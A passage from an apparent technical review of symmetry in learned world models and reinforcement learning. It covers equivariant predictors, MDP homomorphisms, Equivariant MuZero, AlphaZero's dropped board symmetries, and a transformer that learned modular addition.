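Lillemark and colleagues made two benchmarks to test the design. In MNIST World, handwritten digits drift across a canvas that wraps around at the edges, while the agent moves a smaller window over it at random. The models see 50 frames, learn to predict the next 20, and are tested on up to 150. In Block World, an agent walks around a three-dimensional room in which coloured blocks slide and bounce off the walls. The models see 70 frames and predict up to 210 more. The table gives the mean squared error of the predicted images.

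| Model | MNIST World, 20 frames | MNIST World, 150 frames | Block World, 70 frames | Block World, 210 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.0005 | 0.0018 | 0.0006 | 0.0015 |
| Without velocity copies | 0.0041 | 0.0334 | 0.0076 | 0.0096 |
| Without velocity copies or shifts for the agent's movement | 0.1233 | 0.1333 | 0.0096 | 0.0126 |
| Video diffusion model | 0.1448 | 0.2111 | 0.0118 | 0.0217 |
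| Video diffusion model with long-term memory | 0.1277 | 0.1688 | 0.0226 | 0.0226 |
| Recurrent model based on DreamerV3 | not tested | not tested | 0.0164 | 0.0165 |

The diffusion models tended to add objects that weren't there or lose track of existing ones. On MNIST World, the plain diffusion model had a larger error than a completely black image would. But neither diffusion model has a map of its surroundings, so comparing them with the full model doesn't separate the benefit of symmetry from that of having a map.

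The reduced versions of the model are more informative. On MNIST World, shifting the map to compensate for the agent's movement cut the 20-frame error about 30-fold, and adding the velocity copies cut it another 8-fold. Velocity copies without the shift didn't help at all. Feeding the agent's movements to the network as an extra input helped little, leaving the error at 0.1125. The network had the information it needed but didn't learn to use it. In Block World, the shift reduced the error by only about a fifth, while the velocity copies reduced it 13-fold.

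The longer tests show that the model generalises to sequences much longer than those it was trained on, probably because shifting a map is as accurate at step 150 as at step 20. Neither benchmark withholds a range of directions or positions during training, so the results don't show how well the model performs when orbit coverage is low.

In Block World, the encoder has to turn a first-person view into a map seen from above, and making that step exactly equivariant would have required computationally demanding estimates of depth. Lillemark and colleagues left the encoder unconstrained and expected it to learn equivariance from being trained with the shifting memory. They trained a small network to read block positions from the memory, and compared the change in those positions with the true movement of the blocks. The average discrepancy fell from 6.96 units before training to 0.22 afterwards,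 compared with 2.36 for the diffusion model. As in the work of Park and colleagues, an unconstrained part became nearly equivariant because the parts it was connected to required it. This isn't evidence that tracking alone produces the symmetry, because an agent without such a memory would lack that requirement.

The model also did well in a small planning test, in which the agent had to approach a red block. Over eight episodes, the agent using this model finished an average of 0.25 units from the ideal distance, compared with 4.1 units for the agent using the diffusion model and 6.2 for the one using the recurrent model.

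### Why an equivariant model has the same error in every orientation

In *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026), Hongbo Wang trains a model in one range of orientations and tests it in the others, which none of the earlier comparisons does. Wang, a mathematician at Stony Brook University, is the preprint's only author and ran all the experiments on a laptop.

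It begins with a short proof. Let E be the encoder and f the forward model, and write F(s, a) = f(E(s), a) for the predicted next code. For a set of transitions from s to s′ under action a, the relative error is

R = Σ|F(s, a) − E(s′)|² / Σ|E(s′) − E(s)|²

A perfect model has R = 0, and a model that predicts no change in the code has R = 1.

Suppose that E and f are equivariant, and that a transformation g of the scene acts on the codes through a matrix ρ(g) that preserves distances, as a rotation does. Transforming a transition then changes each difference in the numerator to

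F(g·s, g·a) − E(g·s′) = ρ(g)F(s, a) − ρ(g)E(s′) = ρ(g)[F(s, a) − E(s′)]

This has the same length as before because ρ(g) preserves distances. So does each difference in the denominator, so R doesn't change. The model has exactly the same relative error on a set of transitions and on its rotated copy, even if all its training data came from one orientation.

Elesedy and Zaidi's theorem is about the average error over a symmetric distribution, whereas this one applies to each orientation separately. For the agent that has stayed on positions 0 to 4, an equivariant model therefore predicts a right step from 6 as accurately as one from 2. This is useful only if the world has the symmetry.

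The proof makes no assumption about the weights, so it also covers an untrained network with random weights. Wang notes that equal error across orientations means whatever accuracy the model has in one orientation carries over to the others, but it doesn't make the model accurate. Measuring the same error in every orientation therefore confirms that the code works as intended, but isn't an independent discovery. The experiments do show how good the equivariant model is and how badly an ordinary one does without the symmetry.

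Training can't break the symmetry in these networks. Each code is a list of vectors, and each layer takes weighted sums of whole vectors, so rotating the inputs rotates the result whatever the weights are. Between these layers, the network rescales vectors by amounts that depend only on lengths and angles, which rotation doesn't affect. The equivariance error stayed at about one part in a million after training with three optimisers. By contrast, an ordinary layer that started with symmetric weights drifted away from them when Wang trained it on noisy data.

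### What happens outside the training wedge

In the main experiments, the training data covered a 90-degree range of orientations. Wang rotated held-out transitions into other orientations and compared the equivariant model with an ordinary network that had 4.5 to 7.4 times as many parameters and was trained without augmentation. Some tests used PushT, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block across a table. Others used three-dimensional point clouds that moved according to an artificial rule.

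| Test | Equivariant model, any orientation | Ordinary model, training wedge | Ordinary model, worst unseen case | Increase for the ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT, true positions as input | 0.0105 | 0.0166 | 0.269 | 16-fold |
| PushT, learned code | 0.256 | 1.14 | 15.7 | 13-fold |
| Point clouds, rotated | 0.228 | 0.307 | 5.28 | 17-fold |
| Point clouds, rotated and shifted | 0.228 | 0.120 | 18.9 | 25-fold |

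The errors are relative errors from single runs. The increases in the last three rows are medians over five runs.

The ordinary model clearly fails in unfamiliar orientations, but some rows are weaker evidence of this than they look. In the second row, its error is above 1 even in the training wedge, so it had not learned the task. In the last row, most of the increase in error comes from shifting the clouds. The equivariant model first subtracts the centre of each cloud, and the ordinary model would benefit from the same simple step.

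In another test with an artificial rule, the equivariant model's error was 1.17 times as high outside the wedge as inside it. This can't happen if the test uses exact rotated copies of the same transitions, and it conflicts with the paper's statement that deviations never exceeded 0.2%.

In unfamiliar orientations of PushT, the ordinary model still predicted the agent's own movement well, with a relative error of 0.09, but its error for the block's direction rose from 0.77 to 2.33. The agent's movement is nearly a linear function of the inputs, which is easy to extrapolate, whereas the model has to learn how the block turns separately for each orientation.

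#### Recordings from a real robot

Wang repeated the comparison on 1,240 transitions from DROID, a collection of recordings of robot arms. The models had to predict the gripper's position and orientation from its current pose and the commanded movement. The gripper nearly always points downwards in these recordings, so other orientations are unfamiliar to the models. In the original orientations, the two models were about equally accurate, with relative errors of 0.003 and 0.004. Across random rotations, the equivariant model's error stayed the same, while the ordinary model's rose 11-fold.

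The test rotated the recorded data instead of running the robot in these new orientations. This assumes that an arm pointing sideways responds to commands exactly as an arm pointing down does, only rotated. Gravity and joint limits could make that false on a real robot, and rotated recordings can't reveal it.

### Equal error isn't low error

Wang also trained both models on point clouds with different amounts of data from the wedge, with three runs for each amount. With 512 transitions, the equivariant model had a relative error of 0.43 in every orientation, while the ordinary model's error was 0.22 in the wedge and 3.15 across all rotations. The ordinary model had the lower error in the wedge at every amount of data, although the equivariant model happened to do better on rotated clouds in the single runs reported in the table.

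A test with two interacting objects shows one reason for this disadvantage. Each object exerted a twisting force that depended on the product of two vectors, which the equivariant model's layers couldn't compute because they only added and rescaled vectors. The equivariant model's relative error was 0.30 in familiar orientations, compared with 0.07 for the ordinary model. In unfamiliar orientations, the ordinary model's error rose about 12-fold, to roughly 0.8. Adding a vector product to the equivariant model closed about a quarter of the gap in familiar orientations. Most of the remaining gap came from the encoder, which discarded details of the point clouds when it compressed them.

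The artificial rules in most of the other tests helped the equivariant model, because Wang built them from the same kinds of operations the model uses. Real dynamics can be symmetric but hard for such a network to represent. The theorem would still guarantee equal error in that case, but the error could be large.

An equivariant model stays equivariant when applied repeatedly, so its error is the same in every orientation after 16 steps as well as after one. But the error still accumulates. In a two-dimensional test, it grew from about 0.00001 after one step to 0.023 after 16, and the ordinary model did about as well in the orientations it was trained on. An agent that uses an equivariant model to track its position without new observations will therefore still drift, though equally fast in every orientation.

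The ordinary model's error across all rotations also depends on how long it trains. In the learning curve, where every run had the same number of updates, the error never fell below 1.6. When Wang trained the model in full on larger datasets from the wedge, the error fell to about 0.6 with 2,048 transitions, then rose to 0.96 with 8,192 as the model fitted the wedge more closely. More data from the same orientations is therefore an unreliable substitute for the symmetry.

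### Can augmentation replace the architecture?

In all these comparisons, only one model was given the symmetry. Wang also gave it to the ordinary network, through data augmentation. In a simple model that predicts positions directly, full augmentation reduced the ratio of error on unfamiliar cases to error on familiar ones from 67 to 1.06 in two dimensions, and from 951 to 1.46 in three. With enough training data, the augmented network's average error across all rotations became lower than the equivariant model's.

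The augmented network was still not exactly symmetric, with an equivariance error that levelled off at 5% to 8% of the size of its output, several orders of magnitude above the equivariant model's. Wang found no improvement in the equivariance of learned codes, but that measurement relies on the assumption that an ordinary network's codes should rotate in the same way as the equivariant model's, which the training does not require.

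Partial augmentation worked much less well. When the rotated copies covered only half the circle, neither 16 times as much data nor a far larger network closed the gap in error between the two halves. The ratio of the error in the uncovered half to that in the covered half rose from 30 to 49, partly because the error in the covered half fell faster. This agrees with Perin and Deny's finding that networks don't extend a symmetry to poses that are missing from the data.

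An ordinary network can also be almost exactly symmetric without augmentation if a program rotates every input to a standard pose and then rotates the prediction back. In Wang's tests, this method matched the equivariant model except near inputs with no clear standard pose, such as a cloud that is equally wide in two directions.

To find a symmetry without knowing it in advance, Wang learned the generators of transformations to which an artificial rule is equivariant. The search found the three generators of rotations in space for a rule with full rotation symmetry, and one generator for a rule that was symmetric only around one axis. A penalty based on the discovered rotations reduced the ratio of an ordinary predictor's error on unfamiliar cases to its error on familiar ones from 2.25 to 1.09.

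The improvement in this ratio overstates the benefit. The reported figures imply that the error in unfamiliar orientations fell from about 1.0 to 0.63, while the error in familiar ones rose from 0.45 to about 0.58. The search also requires someone to run the rule on transformed inputs. An agent that has never left positions 0 to 4 can't do this for the rest of the ring.

### From prediction to control

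The equal-error result extends to an agent that acts on its predictions if its planner is also symmetric. Wang's planner samples many sequences of actions, keeps those whose predicted final codes are closest to the goal's code, and samples again near them. If the whole task is rotated and the planner samples rotated versions of the same sequences, the predicted distances don't change, so it chooses the rotated version of its original plan. In a symmetric world, the first action then leads to the rotated version of the original next state. The same holds at every step, so the entire path is a rotated copy of the original.

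Wang ran 48 PushT tasks, each in a familiar orientation and in unfamiliar ones. When the agent used the equivariant model with a symmetric planner, the error in the block's final angle was the same in every orientation, to within 0.00005 degrees. With the ordinary model, the error was 3.7 degrees larger in unfamiliar orientations than in the familiar one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 6.0).

An exactly symmetric model doesn't guarantee symmetric behaviour, because the planner can treat directions differently. The original planner limited the horizontal and vertical parts of each move separately, which allowed longer moves along the diagonals. With this planner, the equivariant model's results in individual tasks changed by up to 34 degrees when the task was rotated, although the changes roughly averaged out.

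Over 200 three-dimensional tasks, the ordinary model's orientation error was only 6% larger in unfamiliar orientations. Its one-step predictions had got about 17 times worse in the corresponding prediction test, so bad predictions did surprisingly little damage to control. Frequent replanning may explain this, since the agent sees the true state after each action. The effect was larger in a later test that used only rotations, where the ordinary model's error rose by 40% without augmentation and by 7% with it. The equivariant model's error didn't change.

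In another test, the agent had to bring an object to a goal orientation. It missed by 16.1 degrees in every setting with the equivariant model, whereas with the ordinary model it missed by 15.2 degrees in the familiar setting and by between 14.0 and 48.7 degrees in four unfamiliar ones. Wang makes no claim about success rates. On PushT, both models rarely got the block's position and angle right at the same time.

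Symmetry could also affect how an agent explores. A common method is to train several predictors and send the agent where they disagree, since disagreement suggests a lack of data. When Wang rotated familiar situations, disagreement stayed the same among equivariant predictors but grew about sixfold among ordinary ones. An agent using the ordinary predictors would spend time exploring rotated copies of what it had already seen.

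### When the world breaks the symmetry

Wang also tested both models in worlds where the symmetry did not hold. The rule for the point clouds included an extra term that acted along one fixed direction in space, so an equivariant model couldn't represent it. The experiment combined five strengths of this term, including zero, with five amounts of training data. Wang generated new test transitions from the true rule, because rotating old ones would have given false answers.

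The equivariant model had the lower median error across all orientations in 24 of the 25 combinations. In the other, the ordinary model's median error was slightly lower after five runs and slightly higher after ten. Within the training wedge, however, the ordinary model was more accurate at every strength and every amount of data tested, from 32 transitions up.

The consistent direction across all orientations is suggestive, but no single combination was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. None could have been, because the smallest possible p-value with five runs was 0.0625. With 512 transitions, the equivariant model's error was 0.44 without the extra term and 0.84 with the strongest one, while the ordinary model's was 2.25 and 0.94. Under the strongest term, both models were therefore only a little better than predicting no change. A false symmetry did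 less harm than having no information about the other orientations, but the equivariant model's predictions were hardly usable.

Wang cites concurrent work on other symmetries as independent support, such as γ-World, a video model that treats the players in a scene as interchangeable and can go from two players to four without retraining. γ-World fits the general idea, but it involves a different symmetry group and a different kind of model, so it doesn't test Wang's results. The three companion papers that build on those results don't test them either, and they belong to the same research programme.

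## Experiments on action: planning and control in symmetric environments

An agent has to tell good outcomes from bad ones as well as predict accurately, and rewards often lack symmetries that the dynamics have. Wang's agents behaved the same way in every orientation of PushT, but Wang had rotated the goal along with the rest of the scene. If the goal stays where it is, a good agent has to behave asymmetrically even when its model is perfectly symmetric.

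### How a goal breaks the ring's symmetry

Researchers usually describe such tasks as Markov decision processes (MDPs). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and the expected reward R(s, a). The agent looks for a policy that maximises its total future reward, with a discount factor γ below 1 making later rewards count for less. A state's optimal value is the highest total the agent can expect to collect from that state.

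Suppose the ring agent receives a reward of 1 whenever it arrives at position 5, where there is food, and nothing otherwise. Rotating by one place turns the step from 4 to 5, which earns the reward, into the step from 5 to 6, which doesn't. The other rotations also change the rewards, because they move position 5. The only reflection that preserves the rewards keeps positions 5 and 1 in place and swaps 4 with 6, 3 with 7 and 2 with 0. The dynamics have 16 symmetries, but the task has only two, this reflection and leaving every position where it is.

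The reflection still allows the agent to solve a smaller problem. It can replace its position with its distance from the food, from 0 to 4, and replace "left" and "right" with "towards" and "away". This turns 16 pairs of positions and actions into 8. Ravindran and Barto (2001), in *Symmetries and Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, call such a map a homomorphism. It consists of a map f on states and, for each state s, a map g_s on actions, which together satisfy

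P′(f(s), g_s(a), f(s′)) = sum of P(s, a, s″) over all s″ with f(s″) = f(s′)

R′(f(s), g_s(a)) = R(s, a)

where P′ and R′ belong to the smaller MDP. The map on actions has to depend on the state because "towards" means right at position 4 and left at position 6. An earlier framework by Dean and Givan matched each action only with itself, so it couldn't merge these two positions.

Ravindran and Barto prove that the optimal values in the two MDPs agree, and that any optimal policy for the smaller one can be "lifted" to an optimal policy for the original. If several actions correspond to the same action in the smaller MDP, the lifted policy divides that action's probability equally among them. At position 1, both steps lead towards the food, so the lifted policy takes each half the time, although always stepping right would do equally well.

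Making the food's position part of the state restores the rotations. A state is then a pair (s, q), where s is the agent's position and q is the food's. A step changes s but not q, and the agent is rewarded when the two are equal. Applying the same rotation or reflection to both positions preserves the rewards, so all 16 symmetries return. The new MDP has 64 states, but they reduce to the same five distances as before. An agent that has learned to use distance and direction to approach food at position 5 can also approach food at position 2, provided it can observe where the food is.

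Narayanamurthy and Ravindran prove in *On the Hardness of Finding Symmetries in Markov Decision Processes* that finding such symmetries automatically is as hard as deciding whether two graphs are the same up to relabelling. No known algorithm solves that problem quickly in every case. In the experiments below, the designers specified which symmetry the agents should use.

### A planner needs only the right values

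An agent that plans may not need a fully accurate model. Many planners work by repeatedly updating an estimate v of how good each state is. For a policy π, the update is

(T_π v)(s) = average of R(s, a) + γ·v(s′)

where the average is over the actions that π might choose and the states that might follow. The model enters only through this average. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore call two models value equivalent, for a given set of policies and a given set of functions v, if they always give the same updates.

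On the ring with food at 5, if a planner starts by valuing all positions equally, its values always depend only on distance from the food. Suppose its model swaps left and right at position 1, predicting that a right step leads to 0 and a left step to 2. Positions 0 and 2 are both three steps from the food, so the mistake changes none of the values. The planner still behaves optimally if it chooses a new action after seeing each true position.

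Many other models are just as good for this purpose. Of the ring's 16 transitions, 12 lead to a position that the reflection moves. A model can replace any number of these 12 outcomes with their mirror images without affecting the values, which gives 4,096 possible models. Only 64 of them respect the reflection, and only the true one respects the rotations. A model can therefore get every value right without making symmetric predictions, although one that predicts every transition correctly must make them.

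The number of acceptable models shrinks as the planner considers more policies and functions. Grimm and colleagues prove that with n states, b actions, m independent policies and k independent functions, the acceptable transition tables form a set of dimension at most

n(n·b − m·k)

For the ring, n is 8 and b is 2, and the policies "always left" and "always right" give m = 2. Functions that depend only on the distance from position 5 give k = 5, so the bound is 48. With eight independent functions, the bound is zero and only the true model remains.

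The difference matters when the goal moves. Suppose the food moves to position 2 and the agent is at position 1, where its model swaps left and right. The agent steps left, expecting to reach the food, and arrives at 0. It then steps right, back to position 1, and repeats the mistake forever. A model with rotation symmetry couldn't contain this error unless it swapped left and right at every position, which would have given wrong values for the original task.

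Grimm and colleagues compared value-equivalent models with models trained to predict transitions as accurately as possible. The tasks included moving through four connected rooms, catching a falling object and balancing a pole. The value-equivalent models led to better policies, especially when the models had too little capacity to represent everything. This is a reason for an agent with limited resources to ignore some of its world's structure, possibly including its symmetry.

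Grimm and colleagues also interpret MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, as an application of their principle. MuZero learns a model that predicts rewards, values and good moves instead of future observations. Its training is stricter than the test in the ring example because it checks predictions after whole sequences of actions. Stepping right and then left from position 1 would reveal the swapped model's error, because the agent returns to 1 but the model predicts that it ends at 7.

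### Policies with built-in symmetry

Designers can also give an agent a symmetry without giving it a world model. In 2020, van der Pol, Worrall and colleagues (2020), in *MDP Homomorphic Networks*, built the symmetry into policy networks, using a method that constructs suitable layers automatically. If a transformation g acts on a layer's input through a matrix L_g and on its output through K_g, then any weight matrix W becomes equivariant when replaced by

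average over g of K_g⁻¹·W·L_g

The method applies this averaging formula to many random matrices and extracts a basis for all the equivariant ones. Training then adjusts only the coefficients in this basis, so the layer stays equivariant. Elesedy and Zaidi apply the same kind of averaging to a whole predictor.

The experiments covered three tasks. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a cart, and the correct response to a pole falling right mirrors the response to one falling left. In a small grid world that wraps around at the edges, a predator chases its prey, and the task has four rotational symmetries. In the video game Pong, flipping the screen vertically swaps "up" and "down". The equivariant networks learned faster than ordinary networks with a similar number of parameters in all three tasks. On Pong, they also learned faster than networks trained with either of two forms of data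 augmentation based on the symmetry. In another game, Breakout, the difference between equivariant and ordinary networks was much smaller.

These experiments measure learning speed on a familiar task, not transfer to situations outside the training data. The Pong runs lasted 15 million frames, compared with a more typical 50 to 200 million, so it is also unclear whether ordinary networks would have caught up with more training.

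On CartPole and Pong, the equivariant networks learned fastest, but networks restricted to deliberately non-symmetric weights also learned faster than networks with a random basis for their weights. Van der Pol and colleagues call the second result curious and have no explanation for it. The way a network expresses its weights seems to affect its learning speed independently of symmetry.

### Planning with a symmetric model

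In *Equivariant MuZero*, Deac, Weber and Papamakarios (2023) prove that symmetric networks guarantee symmetric behaviour in MuZero, which isn't obvious because MuZero chooses moves by searching through simulated futures. Their agent has an encoder, a transition model, and networks for rewards, values and the probability of each action. The symmetry group consists of the four rotations of a square map.

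Each code is a list of four arrays, one for each orientation. The encoder applies the same network to all four rotated versions of the map, so a quarter turn of the map only moves the arrays one place along the list. The transition model treats the arrays alike, which preserves this pattern. The reward and value networks first add the arrays together, so their outputs don't change when the map is rotated.

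During the search, the agent records how often it has tried action a in imagined state s, N(s, a), and the average return that followed, Q(s, a). It next tries the action with the highest

Q(s, a) + P(s, a)·c(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

where P here is the policy network's probability for the action and c(s) depends only on the total number of visits to s.

A search on a map and a search on its rotated copy both start with all counts and averages at zero, so their records match. If the records match after t rounds, the formula gives each action in the first search the same score as the rotated action in the second. The second search therefore picks the rotated action and reaches the rotated code. The predicted rewards and values are the same in both searches, so the updated records match after round t + 1. By induction, the records match after every round, and the agent's final choice rotates with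 the map.

The argument requires a unique best action at each step, because a tie-breaking rule such as "prefer left" would treat directions differently. Deac and colleagues suggest breaking ties at random, which makes the action probabilities symmetric, although two runs may still differ.

The agents trained on only five maps of MiniPacman, a simple maze game. They were then tested on the same maps from new starting positions, on rotated copies and on completely different maps. The equivariant agent earned the same average reward on the rotated maps as on the originals, as the theorem guarantees. The ordinary MuZero did significantly worse on both the rotated maps and the different ones. The equivariant agent also did well on the different maps, which is more informative because the theorem covers only rotations of the training maps.

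The advantage shrank when the agents trained on at least 20 times as many maps. Randomly generated mazes come in all orientations, so a larger collection probably contains similar corridors and junctions pointing in every direction.

To find out which components mattered, Deac and colleagues replaced them with ordinary ones. An ordinary policy network made little difference, perhaps because the search could correct its output. But an ordinary encoder reduced the agent's performance to that of standard MuZero, even though the transition model was still equivariant.

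This seems to conflict with the finding by Park and colleagues that an ordinary encoder can learn a symmetry when the parts after it are equivariant. Different training objectives may explain the conflict, since MuZero is trained only to produce codes that yield the right rewards, values and moves, not to predict the next code accurately. Each of the five maps also appeared in only one orientation, so the encoder had little opportunity to learn to encode rotated mazes.

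The second test used Chaser, a similar game with larger mazes and more complicated actions. The agents trained on 500 mazes. The equivariant agent consistently did better than the others, even though it had an ordinary policy network.

### Symmetric dynamics with asymmetric rewards

In the maze games, the map shows everything that matters to the task, including the food, so rotating the map rotates the task. In the parking task studied by Sonmez and colleagues, by contrast, the parking spots stay fixed. Their method builds the symmetry into only the dynamics model. It moves each car to a standard position and heading, predicts how the car will move, and then converts the prediction back to the car's original frame of reference.

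This removes a lot of redundant input. Each car's position, velocity and heading take six numbers, but only its forward and sideways velocities affect how it moves. With two cars, two goals and the controls, the input falls from 28 numbers in the ordinary model to 8 in the symmetric one. For a two-jointed robot arm reaching for a target, it falls from 13 to 8.

Sonmez and colleagues trained symmetric and ordinary models on the same recorded transitions and measured their prediction errors on held-out data. In the parking task, the symmetric model was more accurate when the networks had one hidden layer. With two layers, it learned faster, but the ordinary model caught up. With three, the ordinary model became more accurate. For the robot arm, the symmetric model was slightly more accurate at every network size, most clearly at the smallest.

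They suggest that some of the redundant input helps a large network because it contains the same information in a form that may be easier to use. Their tests don't include positions or headings missing from the training data, where the ordinary model would be expected to struggle. They left training policies with the symmetric model to future work, so these results show the model's effect on prediction but not on control.

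This division would work well on the ring. An agent that has only walked between positions 0 and 4 can learn a rotation-symmetric model there. If someone then tells it that food is at position 6, it can plan to step right twice from position 4. Its reward model must not share the rotation symmetry, because a rotation-symmetric reward model would predict the same reward for a right step from every position.

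### Following a moving reference

Tracking controllers, which make a robot follow a planned path, are a natural case for moving the goal along with the agent. In *Leveraging Symmetry to Accelerate Learning of Trajectory Tracking Controllers*, Welde, Rao and colleagues (2024) include the reference in the state, as the ring example does with the food's position, so the state contains the robot's actual state, the state it should be in, and the reference action. If the cost depends only on the differences between the actual and reference values, moving both together leaves the task unchanged.

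The simplest system is a particle pushed through space by a controlled force. The full state has 15 numbers: two positions, two velocities and a reference force, each with three numbers. A homomorphism reduces these to six, the errors in position and velocity. The policy uses these errors to choose a correction, which it adds to the reference force.

One of the symmetries adds the same velocity to both the particle and its reference. Their positions then shift by an amount that grows with time, but the tracking errors stay the same. Welde and colleagues' theorem allows this because it requires only that each orbit of states leads into a single orbit. The transformation relating two next states can differ from the one relating the original states.

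Gravity removes part of the symmetry for some robots. Astrobee, a robot designed to fly inside the International Space Station, can be turned in any direction without changing its dynamics. A quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, behaves differently when tilted, so its only remaining symmetries are shifts in position and rotations about the vertical axis. Its policy needs the direction of gravity as an input, as well as its distance from the reference.

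Welde and colleagues trained policies with random reference actions and tested them on 20 planned paths. They used the same learning algorithm and settings with and without the reduction. The table gives the average errors over ten training runs.

| System | Position error, ordinary | Position error, symmetric | Rotation error, ordinary | Rotation error, symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle | 298.3 cm | 8.3 cm | not applicable | not applicable |
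| Astrobee | 10.4 cm | 1.3 cm | 0.75 rad | 0.37 rad |
| Quadrotor | 66.3 cm | 28.4 cm | 0.48 rad | 0.25 rad |

The particle's improvement is huge, but the ordinary policy's error of about three metres shows that it had hardly learned the task. Welde and colleagues acknowledge that it struggled and might do better with more careful tuning. Nearly all of the gain also came from symmetry under shifts in position, which alone reduced the error to 10.0 cm. Adding the velocity and force symmetries reduced it to 8.3 cm. Much of the advantage therefore came from giving the policy the difference between two positions instead of the positions themselves, which engineers often do without mentioning symmetry.

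### Go: dropping the symmetry

The best-known case against building in symmetry comes from the game of Go. A Go board has eight rotations and reflections that leave the rules unchanged. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned entirely by playing against itself, trained on all eight versions of each position. During search, it also transformed each position at random before passing it to the network, which averaged out some of the network's biases.

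DeepMind removed both steps in AlphaZero, the successor described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017). The team wanted one program for chess, shogi and Go, and chess and shogi lack these symmetries. For example, pawns move in only one direction, and castling differs between the two sides of the board. AlphaZero won 60 of 100 games of Go against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days.

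This is weaker evidence than it appears. If the programs were equally strong, there would still be about a 6% chance that one of them scored at least 60 out of 100. DeepMind had also made other changes. AlphaGo Zero generated its games with the best player so far, and replaced that player only when a new one won more than 55% of their games, whereas AlphaZero always used its latest network. The match therefore doesn't isolate the effect of symmetry. It also doesn't show that AlphaZero was stronger than the best AlphaGo Zero. Silver and colleagues note that AlphaGo Zero was ultimately trained for 100 times as long, and that they did not reproduce this training.

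AlphaZero plays superhuman Go without being given the board's rotations and reflections. Abundant self-play is a plausible explanation. An empty board looks the same in all eight orientations, and a game of random moves is exactly as likely as any of its rotated or reflected copies. Training might later bias the network toward a particular corner, but the program still samples its moves and adds noise to encourage exploration, so its games probably still include a wide range of play in every part of the board.

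AlphaZero's training used 700,000 batches of 4,096 positions, or about 2.9 billion positions counting repeats, but orbit coverage for complete board positions is probably still low. A middle-game position rarely occurs twice, so the data are unlikely to include all eight versions of it. Local patterns recur often, though, and the same sequence of moves can appear in any corner and in mirror image. A network that relies heavily on local patterns can therefore learn them separately in each orientation.

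This could be enough because, by Tahmasebi and Jegelka's result, the board's eight symmetries reduce the data needed by at most a factor of about eight. DeepMind could generate that much extra experience with the 5,000 processors it used for self-play. A robot that collects data in the real world, or an agent confined to positions 0 to 4, can't get the extra data so easily. The match didn't test AlphaZero on any orientation missing from its training, so its success is little evidence of how it would perform on one.

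### Which parts of the agent must share the symmetry

Behaviour transfers to a transformed task if the overall map from the agent's observations to its actions is equivariant. The agent's components could each break the symmetry, as long as their asymmetries cancelled out. But training in only one orientation provides no data that would make them cancel in other orientations. In practice, the designer needs to build the symmetry into the components that determine the action, or train those components on transformed data.

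The encoder is especially important because it receives the unfamiliar observation. If it gives a rotated maze a code unrelated to the original maze's code, the transition model's symmetry does not help, because that symmetry covers only transformed versions of familiar codes. This fits the results of Equivariant MuZero, where using an ordinary encoder removed the whole benefit. The policy network mattered less there because it only guided a search, but in an agent without a search it would determine the action directly.

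The planner must also treat transformed actions alike, including when it breaks ties or, as in Wang's tests, limits the size of a movement.

If the goal is part of the observation and moves with the scene, the reward model should have the full symmetry. If the goal stays fixed, the reward model and the policy should have only the symmetries that keep the goal in place. The dynamics model can use the full symmetry in both cases. For a single fixed goal, a dynamics model with less symmetry might also be enough, like the ring model that swaps left and right at position 1, but that model fails as soon as the food moves to position 2.

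## Symmetry inside networks that were not given it

Designers built a symmetry into most of the agents that coped with rotated mazes and unfamiliar orientations. Some networks become symmetric without having it built in, either because they predict well or because of something else in their training. The clearest evidence comes from very small networks that learn arithmetic, because almost their whole calculation can be traced. For larger networks, researchers rely on less direct measurements, which differ from study to study.

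### A network that learned to add on a ring

In modular addition, a network receives two whole numbers a and b between 0 and P − 1, and has to give the remainder when a + b is divided by P. This is the ring problem with P positions and steps of any length. The old position is a, the step is b, and the answer is the new position. Adding k to a therefore adds k to the correct answer, modulo P.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on this task with P = 113. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicates that 6 comes after 5. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon fitted those pairs perfectly but did badly on the rest until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100%.

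The trained network adds numbers by adding angles. On the ring of eight positions, each step is 45 degrees, so 6 + 3 would become 270 + 135 = 405 degrees. This is 45 degrees past a full turn, which corresponds to position 1.

1. Turn each number into a point on a circle, given by the cosine and sine of its angle. The number 6 becomes (0, −1), and 3 becomes (−0.71, 0.71).
2. Combine the points using the rules for the cosine and sine of a sum. The cosine is 0 × (−0.71) − (−1) × 0.71 = 0.71, and the sine is (−1) × (−0.71) + 0 × 0.71 = 0.71. This is the point at 45 degrees, or position 1.
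3. Give each possible answer c a score, which is the cosine of the angle between c and this point. Position 1 scores 1, its neighbours 0 and 2 score 0.71, and the opposite position, 5, scores −1.
4. Repeat with other frequencies and add up the scores. If each position now corresponds to 135 degrees, position 1 still scores 1, but 0 and 2 score −0.71. The totals are 2 for position 1 and at most 0 for every other position.

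The last step matters more on a larger ring. With 113 positions and only the lowest frequency, the right answer would score just 0.0015 higher than its neighbours. The trained network mainly used five frequencies, at which the numbers from 0 to 112 go round the circle 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times.

Each score has the form cos(w(a + b − c)), where w is the angle for one position. Adding k to both a and c leaves the score unchanged, and so does negating all three numbers. If the network followed this method exactly, its scores would therefore have all the ring's rotation and reflection symmetries.

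Nanda and colleagues found that a weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95% of the variation in the network's scores, so the asymmetric part can account for at most about 5%. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the predictions much worse, while removing everything except the five frequencies reduced the loss (the quantity that training minimises) by 70%. The network therefore relied on the symmetric part, and the rest mostly made its predictions worse.

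The result extends beyond transformers. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026), an image-generating network that learned modular addition from pictures also combined periodic features using trigonometric identities.

### Why the addition network became symmetric

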